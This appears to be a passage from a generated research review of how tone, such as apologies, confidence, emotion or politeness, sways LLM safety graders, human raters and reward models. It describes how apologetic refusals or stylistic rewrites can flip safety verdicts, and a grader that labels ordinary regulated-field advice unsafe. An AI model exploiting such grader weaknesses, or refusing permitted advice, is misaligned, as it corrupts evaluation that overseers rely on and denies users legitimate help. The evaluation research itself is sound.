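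Some of the additions, such as a disclaimer or a moral reflection, changed only the tone. Together, these changed 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's and at most 0.6% of any other language model's. Additions that also made a claim, such as a refusal, changed about three times as many verdicts in the two vulnerable models. This again suggests that tone alone has a small effect on safety verdicts.

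An anxious tone in a response can make a grader more accurate. When responses began with a disclaimer, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten harmful ones it had previously missed, and it changed no verdicts from harmful to harmless. The disclaimer's warning that the text was dangerous may have made the grader look for danger.

The bias also affects some models' responses more than others. The apologetic refusal changed GPT-4o mini's verdict on 39% of the harmful responses from Vicuna 13B, an older open model, but on only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So the grader would favour some models even if they all apologised equally often.

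Repeating the grading doesn't solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, the apologetic refusal still changed 18.2% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts. Instructing the grader to ignore tone and look only for specific, usable harmful content helped much more, reducing the rate from 19.9% to 1.7%.

But the original instructions also included a rule to judge content and not tone, and a warning about responses that refuse first and then comply. Adding such a sentence isn't enough without checking that it works. The new instructions may also have made the grader stricter in general, which would leave fewer harmful responses close to the line between safe and unsafe.

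In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 graders definitions of safety that differed from the ones the graders seemed to have learned, but they rarely changed their verdicts. An instruction to ignore apologies may work better because the grader only has to apply its usual definition more carefully, rather than adopt a new one.

### Style and disagreement among safety graders

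Safety is harder to grade when the response is ordinary advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini respond to 300 requests in areas such as finance and hiring, then rewrite each response in ten styles. Some rewrites were more enthusiastic, cautious, formal or casual, and others were longer or shorter. Six graders then answered yes-or-no questions about each version, including whether it was safe.

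The table shows how consistently each grader judged the safety of different versions of the same response. Krippendorff's alpha can be read like kappa:

| Grader | Same verdict | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.9% | 0.13 |
| Command A | 98.4% | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5% | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.8% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 0.34 |

GPT-4o mini changed its verdict least often, but only because it labelled nearly every response safe. When it labelled one version of a response unsafe, it usually labelled the other versions safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict more often but has the highest alpha, because it used both labels and mostly gave the same label to every version of a response.

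Some of these changes may be correct. Enthusiastic advice to buy a risky investment is arguably less safe than cautious advice to buy it, and a shortened response may have lost a warning. The figures also pool all ten styles, so they don't show how much tone contributed.

The graders disagreed with one another even more. On the original English responses, they gave the same safety verdict 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while the other graders accepted most of it. For requests involving violence or crime, where the danger is more obvious, alpha was 0.60.

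### Panels of graders

One way to reduce a grader's bias is to have several graders vote. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three panels, each deciding by majority. One had the larger models from each family, another had the smaller ones, and the third, called Strong, had only Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

One panel included Command R Plus because artefacts affected it little. The panel's other two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, agreed well with people and had opposite position biases. Llama favoured the response shown first by 18 points, and Claude favoured the second by 16. All three panels agreed with people on 70% or 71% of pairs, about as often as the best single grader. The Strong panel was the least affected by artefacts, but apologies and position still influenced it.

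The apology bias remained because two of the panel's members, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, preferred the apology and the third, Command R Plus, was neutral, so no opposite bias could cancel it. In the tie test, Llama 3 70B must have chosen the apology at least 66% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet at least 46%. If their choices were independent, both would have chosen it in at least 30% of comparisons, forming a majority however Command R Plus voted.

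Adding Command R, which penalized apologies, might have brought the average closer to zero. But the two errors would cancel only if they were about equally large, and an update to either model could change that. A panel of graders that each pass the tie test would be safer. The Strong panel's advantage is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose its members using the results on the same pairs.

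Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results point to another problem with panels. Voting works well when graders apply the same standard and make different mistakes. If one member labels all financial advice from a chatbot unsafe and two others don't, the result follows the majority's definition of safety. Someone assembling a panel should check that its members use the same definition of "safe" before counting their votes.

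### Emotional answers and helpfulness

Emotional wording can have a much larger effect when graders judge which answer is better rather than which is safer. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six graders for 12 biases, including one they called sentiment bias. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each mathematics or science question, then rewrote one of the two in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

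These are the percentages of verdicts that stayed the same after the rewrite:

| Grader | Better answer cheerful | Better answer sad | Better answer angry | Better answer fearful | Worse answer rewritten, all tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80 | 66 | 64 | 64 | 91–95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68 | 27 | 37 | 25 | 89–92 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 34 | 24 | 36 | 97–99 |
| GLM-4 | 77 | 31 | 38 | 27 | 91–95 |
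| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 97–98 |
| Qwen2 72B | 73 | 31 | 28 | 24 | 87–93 |

Five of the six graders usually stopped choosing the better answer when it sounded sad, angry or fearful. Emotion in the worse answer changed little, since the graders had already rejected that answer. Ye and colleagues' summary gives GPT-4o a score of 70%, averaged over all eight conditions, but GPT-4o kept almost all of its verdicts when the worse answer was emotional and changed most of them when the better answer was.

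Graders from late 2026 do no better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 (the successor to Haiku 4.5), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the same rewrites. When the better answer was rewritten to sound angry, fearful or sad, the models kept only 9% to 42% of their verdicts. But a note claiming that someone had verified a wrong answer reversed at most 2.3% of their correct verdicts.

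The rewrites might have damaged the answers as well as changing their tone. To check this, Subramanian had GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 compare each rewrite with the original, and kept only the rewrites that both models judged to have the same final answer and substance. The results changed by a few points at most, so lost content probably doesn't explain them, although the models may have missed some loss of clarity.

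Emotional wording also affects decision models, a newer and cheaper kind of grader that returns a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight of them. Rewriting the better answer in emotional language lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and tone affected these models more than any other source of bias in the test.

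*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compared ordinary graders, which write one word at a time, with graders that refine a whole passage at once. When a grader of either kind changed its verdict after an emotional rewrite, it moved away from the emotional answer in 97% of cases.

### Whether the penalty is a mistake

This can be called a bias because anger doesn't change the mathematics, so it shouldn't matter to a grader that is supposed to pick the more accurate answer. But Lukassen and colleagues explain that both answers in each pair were meant to be correct and complete, and that the worse one was only less clear and coherent. The test therefore shows that tone can outweigh clarity, but not that a grader would prefer a calm wrong answer to an angry right one.

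The graders also had some reason to consider tone. They had to compare the answers on six criteria, including helpfulness, and ignore order, length and the assistants' names, but they had no instruction to ignore tone. One question was whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page running from "lever" to "litter". The angry answer included the phrase "not rocket science" and ended with "Get it right!" Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the tone "confrontational and condescending", and many people would find such an answer less helpful.

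That defence is weaker for sadness and fear, which don't insult anybody, although they still distract from a technical explanation. It also doesn't apply when an evaluator reports the result as accuracy. One could settle much of the question by running the test with two sets of instructions, one asking which answer is more helpful and the other asking only which is more accurate. A tone penalty under the second set would clearly be a mistake. Adding pairs in which the calm answer is wrong would show how serious that mistake is.

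Tone may sway a grader less when it scores each answer separately. When Subramanian had a small decision model, Kev-4B, choose between two answers, 7% to 40% of its verdicts stayed the same after a sad, angry or fearful rewrite, compared with 44% to 70% when it scored them one at a time. Perhaps direct comparison draws attention to the contrast in tone. Given the earlier finding that choosing between texts makes graders less sensitive to the wording of their instructions, the format that is safer for the tone of instructions may be worse for the tone of answers.

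Another option is to look for emotional wording before grading. When Ye and colleagues asked models to identify possible biases in the grading material, GPT-4 Turbo recognised the emotional wording in 96% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 72%. A program could send the flagged cases to a person, or have a model rewrite both answers in a neutral tone, though the rewrites would need to be checked for lost meaning.

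### Confident, hedged and friendly wording

Most responses aren't furious or tearful, so smaller differences in tone, such as how confident a response sounds, may matter more in practice. "It's about 90 °C" and "I think it's probably about 90 °C" give the same answer to the question about boiling water, and a grader that has the right answer should mark both correct.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that model graders were biased against hedged answers, while human graders hardly reacted to the hedging. The humans judged 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones correctly. But they saw only 100 answers, split into three groups, which is too few to rule out a human bias of several percentage points.

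*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested LLM judges for 12 biases. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a higher bias score for assertive wording (35.3) than for emotional wording (22.3). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model, was still highly susceptible to several of the biases.

However, confidence is sometimes relevant. A doctor who says "it might be a sprain" makes a different claim from one who says "it's a sprain", and a grader judging honesty should rate the claim that matches the evidence higher. Researchers testing hedging should therefore specify whether the grader is judging the answer itself or how well its confidence matches the evidence.

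There is little evidence that models give friendlier answers higher grades. The friendly ending in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test barely changed win rates, and cheerful rewrites in Ye and colleagues' test made graders less likely to choose the better answer. Neither test measures ordinary warmth well, because the ending was a stock phrase and a cheerful tone may sound out of place in a solution to an equation. A better test would add one kind sentence, such as "That's a confusing topic, so it's a good thing to ask about", to answers where a teacher might say it.

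### When tone should count

In some tasks, tone is part of what makes a response good. Someone who tells a chatbot that they are thinking of hurting themselves needs it to recognise the danger and point them to help, and a cold reply could make them stop talking. A grader therefore needs to assess tone, but separately from whether the response recognised the danger, because a single overall score could let kind words make up for a missed warning sign.

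Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, dealt with this by scoring different qualities separately. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users complained that newer models had lost its empathy. The researchers ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm, five times each. A model grader scored all 2,100 responses from 1 to 10 on six qualities, of which three matter most here:

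| Score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total of all six | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The differences in empathy and in the weighted total were not statistically significant. But GPT-5-mini was significantly better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis and significantly worse at avoiding unsafe advice. An evaluator who saw only the total would have missed both changes, because they largely cancelled out.

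Averaging over a conversation can hide low scores in individual turns. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm described acute distress. GPT-4o's average for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, although its average for the whole conversation was 6.76. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. An empathetic tone in those turns could not have made up for failing to notice the danger.

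The finding that empathy stayed the same is less secure. Typical scores were around 9 out of 10, which leaves little room to show a difference, and the grader's scores may not reflect whatever users had noticed. No people scored the responses for comparison, and Michael Keeman founded the company that runs the scoring platform. The same laboratory released a dedicated grader in August 2026, described in *aipsy-judge* (2026), but had not yet validated it against human raters.

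Separate scores also don't guarantee separate judgements, because warm wording could raise a grader's score for crisis detection as well as for empathy. To check this with a version of the tie test, a tester could add a sentence such as "That sounds really painful, and I'm glad you told me" to responses that miss a sign of danger. The empathy score may reasonably rise, but the crisis detection score should not change.

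## Tone preferences of human raters

Developers use people's choices to train models and to check model graders, but tone affects those choices too. Raters tend to reward confident wording and penalise evasive wording. Whether they also reward politeness and warmth depends on the prompts, the raters and how researchers measure tone.

### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording makes people overlook mistakes. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. The models received a hidden instruction to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", except in a baseline version, which had none.

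Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response, and their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers also checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of responses in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

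The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, but the researchers found the most errors there. The crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones.

The researchers' percentages imply that they checked only about 50 to 60 responses per style, so chance could explain why they found more errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between the researchers' and crowdworkers' figures, which grew from 5 points for cautious responses to 22 for assertive ones. Hosking and colleagues also note that cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in cautious responses, but not why the crowdworkers found more.

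Another result suggests how a confident tone might mislead people. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response to a different prompt as an attention check. The crowdworkers marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the prompt doesn't affect whether a fact is true. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts, and a confident tone may lead people to report fewer errors. People hardly reacted to hedging in the small 2024 test of uncertain answers, so the bias may depend on how hard the facts are to check.

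Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with quality scores from a separate group. Better responses may sound more confident, so the correlation alone isn't evidence of bias.

### Traits that win votes

On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, visitors type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, a set of tools they have since updated, analysed 10,000 English conversations from the site. For each of 40 traits, such as "is more polite", Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the response that showed more of the trait, or said that the trait didn't distinguish them. The researchers then compared these picks with people's votes:

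strength = kappa × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which Gemini picked one response. Kappa measures how far its picks agreed with the votes. Gemini saw the responses in random order, so chance agreement is 0.5 and the formula for kappa becomes

kappa = (agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × agreement − 1

For example, one response was more confident than the other in 43% of pairs, and voters preferred the more confident one about 61.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore 0.23, and strength is 0.23 × 0.43, or about 0.10. A negative strength means voters tended to choose the response with less of the trait.

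Findeis and colleagues analysed two other collections in the same way. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, mostly about values and controversial subjects, with participants from 75 countries. These are the strengths for human choices:

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
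| Makes more confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Is more polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Has a friendlier tone | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Uses more formal language | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Is more verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Confidence is the only one of these tones that people clearly rewarded in all three collections. The strength of −0.07 for avoidance on Chatbot Arena understates the penalty, because strength is always small for a rare trait. The two responses differed in avoidance in only 11% of pairs, but the more avoidant one lost in about 83% of those pairs. Many avoidant responses are probably refusals, so voters may have objected to not getting an answer rather than to the tone.

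Politeness made no difference on Chatbot Arena. One response was politer than the other in 42% of pairs, and it won about half of these, compared with about 70% in MultiPref and 63% in PRISM. Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own questions, and someone who needs a working spreadsheet formula may not care whether the answer is polite. Politeness may matter more in PRISM, where people discussed subjects such as religion and politics.

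Length could also explain part of the politeness result. Findeis and colleagues measured each trait separately, and longer responses have more room for courteous phrases. If raters in MultiPref simply liked long responses, they would appear to prefer polite ones too.

The politeness labels are also uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs to check Gemini's labels. Their agreement on whether the two responses differed in politeness was barely above chance (kappa 0.09), although they always chose the same response when both saw a difference. Labels can depend on which model assigns them. In a comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses as more polite (0.47), but Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them as less polite (−0.22). Relabelling the votes with a second model would show whether the differences between the three collections are real.

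### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo

In MultiPref, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo mostly rewarded the same traits, but to different degrees. The strength of the preference for formal language was 0.10 to 0.11 among experts, 0.12 to 0.13 among non-experts and 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo. For verbosity, it was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. These differences are among the largest that Findeis and colleagues found. For politeness, the groups differed by at most 0.06.

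Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo may follow simpler rules than experts do. If experts pay more attention to content, surface traits would predict their choices less well. But the experts may instead have disagreed with one another more, since inconsistent choices would also bring every strength closer to zero. GPT-4 Turbo's figures may also be high because a language model labelled the traits, and the two models may apply a similar standard of formality that differs from people's.

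### Arena's sentiment control

Arena tries to separate a model's style from its quality by estimating both from the same votes. Its usual ranking gives each model a strength β, chosen so that differences in strength predict who wins. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style in August 2024:

P(left wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

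Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. Each z is the difference between the two responses in one feature, such as length, and γ is the weight of that feature. A program finds the values of β and γ that best predict the votes. If a model wins only because it writes more, the length term accounts for those wins and the model's β falls.

The length variable is the difference between the two responses' token counts divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens count for more when the responses are short. The value is 20/60, or 0.33, for responses of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520. Controlling for length and formatting lowered GPT-4o mini and Grok-2-mini in the ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

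In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emoji and the tone of the response. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted tones into five categories, from "very negative" (angry or sarcastic, for example) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic). They estimated the weights with and without the terms for length and formatting:

| Feature | With length and formatting | Without |
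|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Number of emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Length | 0.2381 | not included |

Voters favoured friendly and enthusiastic responses over neutral ones, whereas model graders in earlier tests disfavoured cheerful rewrites. Length and formatting accounted for about a third of the advantage of a very positive tone. Emoji had almost no effect.

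The weight for length is about eight times the weight for a very positive tone. If the features are measured in standard deviations, as is usual for such comparisons, an increase of one standard deviation in "very positive" would raise a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 50.7%, while the same increase in length would raise it to 55.9%.

With all these terms included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The shifts reflect length and formatting as well as tone. Findeis and colleagues found the experimental Llama more enthusiastic than the version Meta released to the public in nearly every pair (strength 0.95), but also more verbose (0.97).

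Chen and colleagues also published simple win rates, which appear to show much larger effects. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures don't adjust for length or for which model wrote the response, so a good model that is usually cheerful would raise the win rates of positive responses even if nobody cared about cheerfulness. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask for insults with prompts such as "Roast me".

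Even the full statistical model doesn't control for whether a particular response is correct. It controls for each language model's average quality, but a language model may be curt in the same responses where it makes mistakes. An older copy of LMArena's post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* includes an example of a negative response. A user asked how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The response criticised the wording of the question and then said seven, when the answer is one. Anyone who voted against it may have disliked the tone, the answer or both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that warmer responses may also be better.

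### Evidence that people prefer less warmth

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Their measure, HumT, estimates how much a text sounds like a particular person speaking. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to compare the probability of the text s after "He said" or "She said" with its probability after "It said":

HumT(s) = log [P(he or she said s) / P(it said s)]

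"Hello!" gets a positive score because people say it, while computer code gets a negative one. A similar measure of warmth compares speakers such as "the friend" and "the mentor" with speakers such as "the stranger" and "the dictator".

Cheng and colleagues examined five preference datasets, four with people's choices and one, UltraFeedback, with GPT-4's. In all five, the preferred responses were less human-like and less warm on average. The difference in human-likeness was largest in PRISM, at about 4%. But for greetings, the preferred replies were slightly more human-like, though not significantly so.

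Some of the pairs suggest that tone wasn't always the reason for a voter's choice. When a user asked "how old are you?", the rejected response claimed to be 30 and the preferred one explained that it was an AI. A voter could have chosen the second because it was true. HumT also scores only the first 300 characters of a response, so the score depends heavily on openings such as "No problem, I can help you with that!" A voter who dislikes waiting for the answer might reject that response but not mind a kind word at the end.

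Cheng and colleagues had people compare responses from an ordinary Llama 3 8B and a version trained to sound less human-like. Of 500 prompts where the responses clearly differed, a majority of raters chose the less human-like response for 40% and the ordinary one for 36%, which is not a significant difference. Some people called the ordinary responses "personable", and others called them "too friendly". One objected to an AI implying that it was sorry, since it doesn't feel things.

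*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found almost no connection between tone and preference in HH-RLHF, a collection of about 169,000 pairs of responses that Anthropic published for training helpful and harmless assistants. Whether people chose a response correlated at only 0.017 with its sentiment and −0.007 with its number of politeness markers.

These correlations are weak evidence that raters ignored tone. Each entry in the collection contains a whole conversation, and the two entries in a pair differ only in the last reply. The example entries and average lengths in the paper suggest that Oprea and Bâra measured the whole conversation. If so, most of the variation in politeness came from text that both entries shared.

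Suppose that raters always chose the reply with exactly one more politeness marker. If the number of markers in the shared text had a standard deviation of 5, the correlation between an entry's marker count and whether it was chosen would be only about 0.10 across all entries. Subtracting one entry's count from the other's would cancel the shared markers and reveal the preference.

### How the findings fit together

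Different prompts and raters explain only some of the conflict. Findeis and colleagues found that people in the PRISM collection rewarded politeness and friendliness, while Cheng and colleagues found that the same people preferred less warmth. Part of the disagreement must therefore come from how the studies measured tone.

A response can be polite but distant ("I would respectfully suggest consulting a physician") or warm but not especially polite ("Oh no, you poor thing!"). PRISM's raters rewarded formal language even more than politeness and slightly penalised casual language, which fits HumT's finding that they preferred socially distant responses. The result for friendliness is harder to reconcile with that finding. The two may differ because Gemini judged friendliness from the whole response, while GPT-2 estimated warmth from the opening. A response that opens with plain facts and ends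 with encouragement could therefore be rated friendly but not warm.

Neither analysis controlled for which model wrote each response, and this omission alone can reverse a result. Suppose that a strong model beats a weak one 70% of the time when their tones match, and that cheerfulness adds 5 percentage points to either model's chance of winning. The strong model is cheerful in 20% of its responses and the weak one in 80%.

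| Strong model | Weak model | Share of all pairs | Cheerful response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Cheerful | 64% | 35% |
| Cheerful | Neutral | 4% | 75% |

In pairs where only one response is cheerful, the cheerful one wins 37% of the time, even though every voter likes cheerfulness. Arena's regression would avoid the mistaken conclusion that voters dislike cheerfulness, because it estimates each model's strength separately. Many responses in the older collections came from models of very different quality, so a similar pattern could have contributed to HumT's result. Adding the HumT score to Arena's regression would test this.

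The evidence suggests that Arena's voters, on average, slightly prefer positive responses to neutral ones, and that people dislike some kinds of artificial friendliness. The near-zero correlations in HH-RLHF are only weak evidence against either conclusion.

### Taste and error

A preference for a certain tone is a mistake only if it makes someone misjudge something else. When two responses give the same correct advice about a headache, picking the kinder one is a matter of taste, but it is an error if the kinder one recommends a dangerous dose and the user picks it because it sounds caring. An Arena vote does not distinguish between these cases.

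People differ in the tone they prefer, and the same person may want different tones in different situations. In an update described by Storyboard18, OpenAI let ChatGPT users choose more or less enthusiasm and emoji after some complained of flattery and others of coldness.

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, studied how preferences depend on the situation. In their scenarios, a speaker gives feedback on a performance, such as a piano piece, and the speaker's opinion of it is given as 0 to 3 hearts. The speaker wants to be informative, kind or both, or has no stated goal. The 156 evaluators preferred feedback written for the stated goal over feedback written for another goal in about 66% of comparisons when people wrote the feedback and 75% when language models did. The evaluators knew both the speaker's opinion and the goal, so it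 was not a mistake to choose gentler words for a speaker who wanted to be kind.

The same evaluators preferred feedback from language models to feedback from people in 66% of trials. This is weaker evidence about tone, because the two kinds of feedback could also differ in fluency and detail.

To find errors of judgement, researchers need responses whose accuracy they already know. They could write four answers to the question about boiling water at 3,000 metres:

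| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It's about 90 °C. | I think it's about 90 °C, but I'm not sure. |
| Wrong | It's about 97 °C. | I think it's about 97 °C, but I'm not sure. |

With many such questions, and each rater seeing only one version of each, the researchers could count how often people accept the wrong answers. They would also need to count how often people reject the correct ones. If people reject more hedged answers whether they are right or wrong, hedging has made them stricter but no better at spotting mistakes. Hosking and colleagues' results can't rule this out, because they compare overall error rates and don't show which errors the crowdworkers caught.

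One group of raters should judge accuracy, and another should say which answer they would rather receive. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had first looked for errors gave quality scores that depended more on those errors, so asking one person both questions could change how they respond to the second. As with model graders, being swayed by a confident tone is clearly a mistake only if it affects the accuracy judgements.

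Researchers could also include questions that nobody can answer with certainty, where hedging is the honest response, and see whether people still prefer a confident response.

For ordinary votes, researchers could ask people to choose between responses, show them a reliable fact-check, and then ask them to choose again. People who switch away from a confident but wrong response probably made an error the first time, while those who still prefer it are more likely to be expressing taste. A control group should vote twice without the fact-check, since some people change their minds anyway.

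A site like Arena could also measure the effect of tone directly by rewriting a random half of the responses in a warmer tone without changing the content. Random assignment would prevent better models or easier questions from getting the warm wording more often. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and the same method would work for tone.

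## Whether raters' tone preferences carry over into trained models

Raters' preference for a tone can carry over, grow or disappear when a reward model learns from their choices, and again when a chatbot learns from the reward model. Reward models clearly favour confident wording, as raters do, but favour politeness only slightly. They favour flattery no more than people do. There is less evidence about what chatbots learn from reward models.

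### Flattery, length and jargon

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models exaggerate people's preferences. The study used pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, with 100 questions for each of five features. For flattery, every question contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

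GPT-4o made each flattery pair by rewriting a response to be more agreeable, then rewriting that new version to remove the agreeable language. The comparison used only the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting, such as corrected grammar, should appear in both.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preferences, scored the same pairs. This is how often the response with more of the feature won:

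| Feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | About the same as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Slightly less often than with people |
| Longer wording | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

The reward models usually favoured padded text, which people usually rejected, and they favoured jargon more than twice as often as people did. They did not favour flattery more than people did.

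Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as graders. The models chose the flattering response in about 75% to 85% of pairs. A developer who used them instead of people to label training data could therefore introduce a preference for flattery that the human raters didn't have.

The second measure was how often a model's choice differed from the human majority. For flattery, the reward models differed in 40.6% of pairs, even though their overall rate was close to people's. The human verdicts were themselves unreliable, so this may not be a serious failure. The researchers scored a unanimous vote as full agreement and a 2–1 vote as two-thirds, which gave an average of 74.1% for flattery. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, because they would be unanimous a quarter of the time. The comparison is rough because raters could also call a tie, but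 a majority verdict on a single flattery pair probably means little.

The overall rate of about 50% is more informative, although its margin of error is about 11 points with 85 usable pairs. The responses in the flattery pairs also differed in more than tone, because GPT-4o's instructions suggested validating the user's perspective. Someone who rejected the flattering response may have disliked the agreement rather than the warm words.

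The result for jargon suggests how a reward model's preferences can come to differ from people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained jargon, the training labels favoured it 54.4% of the time. The reward models' rate of 47.5% is lower, so the preference did not grow during training. It looks excessive only when compared with people's choices between responses that differed mainly in jargon. In ordinary responses, jargon may often accompany real expertise. A reward model that has learned this association will also reward jargon that adds nothing, much as some safety graders favour responses that contain an apology.

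### Politeness

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked at politeness more directly. They trained small reward models on two collections of human choices: PRISM and Community Alignment, which also contains people's choices between chatbot responses. They repeated the training 25 times on each collection, leaving out a different group of people each time. For every pair of responses, they could then calculate

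memorisation = P(correct choice | pair in training) − P(correct choice | pair left out)

A high value means that the reward model got the pair right only because the answer was in its training data. For pairs outside that data, a correct choice must come from something more general, such as a learned preference for long responses.

The researchers then trained another model to predict these probabilities from features of the responses and information about the raters. The table shows how much each group of features contributed, on average, to the predictions for pairs left out of training:

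| Features | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the response | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Strength of people's preference | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Information about the rater | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Politeness | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Politeness mattered little in either collection. In Community Alignment, it contributed only about a third as much as length and complexity, and differences between models can't explain this because a single model wrote all the responses. They might explain the result in PRISM, where some of the 21 models that wrote the responses may have been politer than others. Model identity would then account for part of the effect of politeness.

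The effect was small but in the expected direction. In Community Alignment, the reward models tended to predict unseen choices better when people had preferred the politer response, and in PRISM they did worse when people had preferred the ruder one. A preference for politeness therefore seems to pass from raters to reward models, but only weakly. Politeness also contributed little to memorisation (0.02 in PRISM and 0.04 in Community Alignment).

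These are associations, and Verhoeven and colleagues did not vary the politeness of any response to see whether its reward changed. Their reward models were also small, with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A check on PRISM with three billion parameters gave similar results, but much larger reward models could differ.

### Confidence and agreement

Confident wording had a much larger effect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led a standard ranking, on questions with known answers. It compared the wording "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

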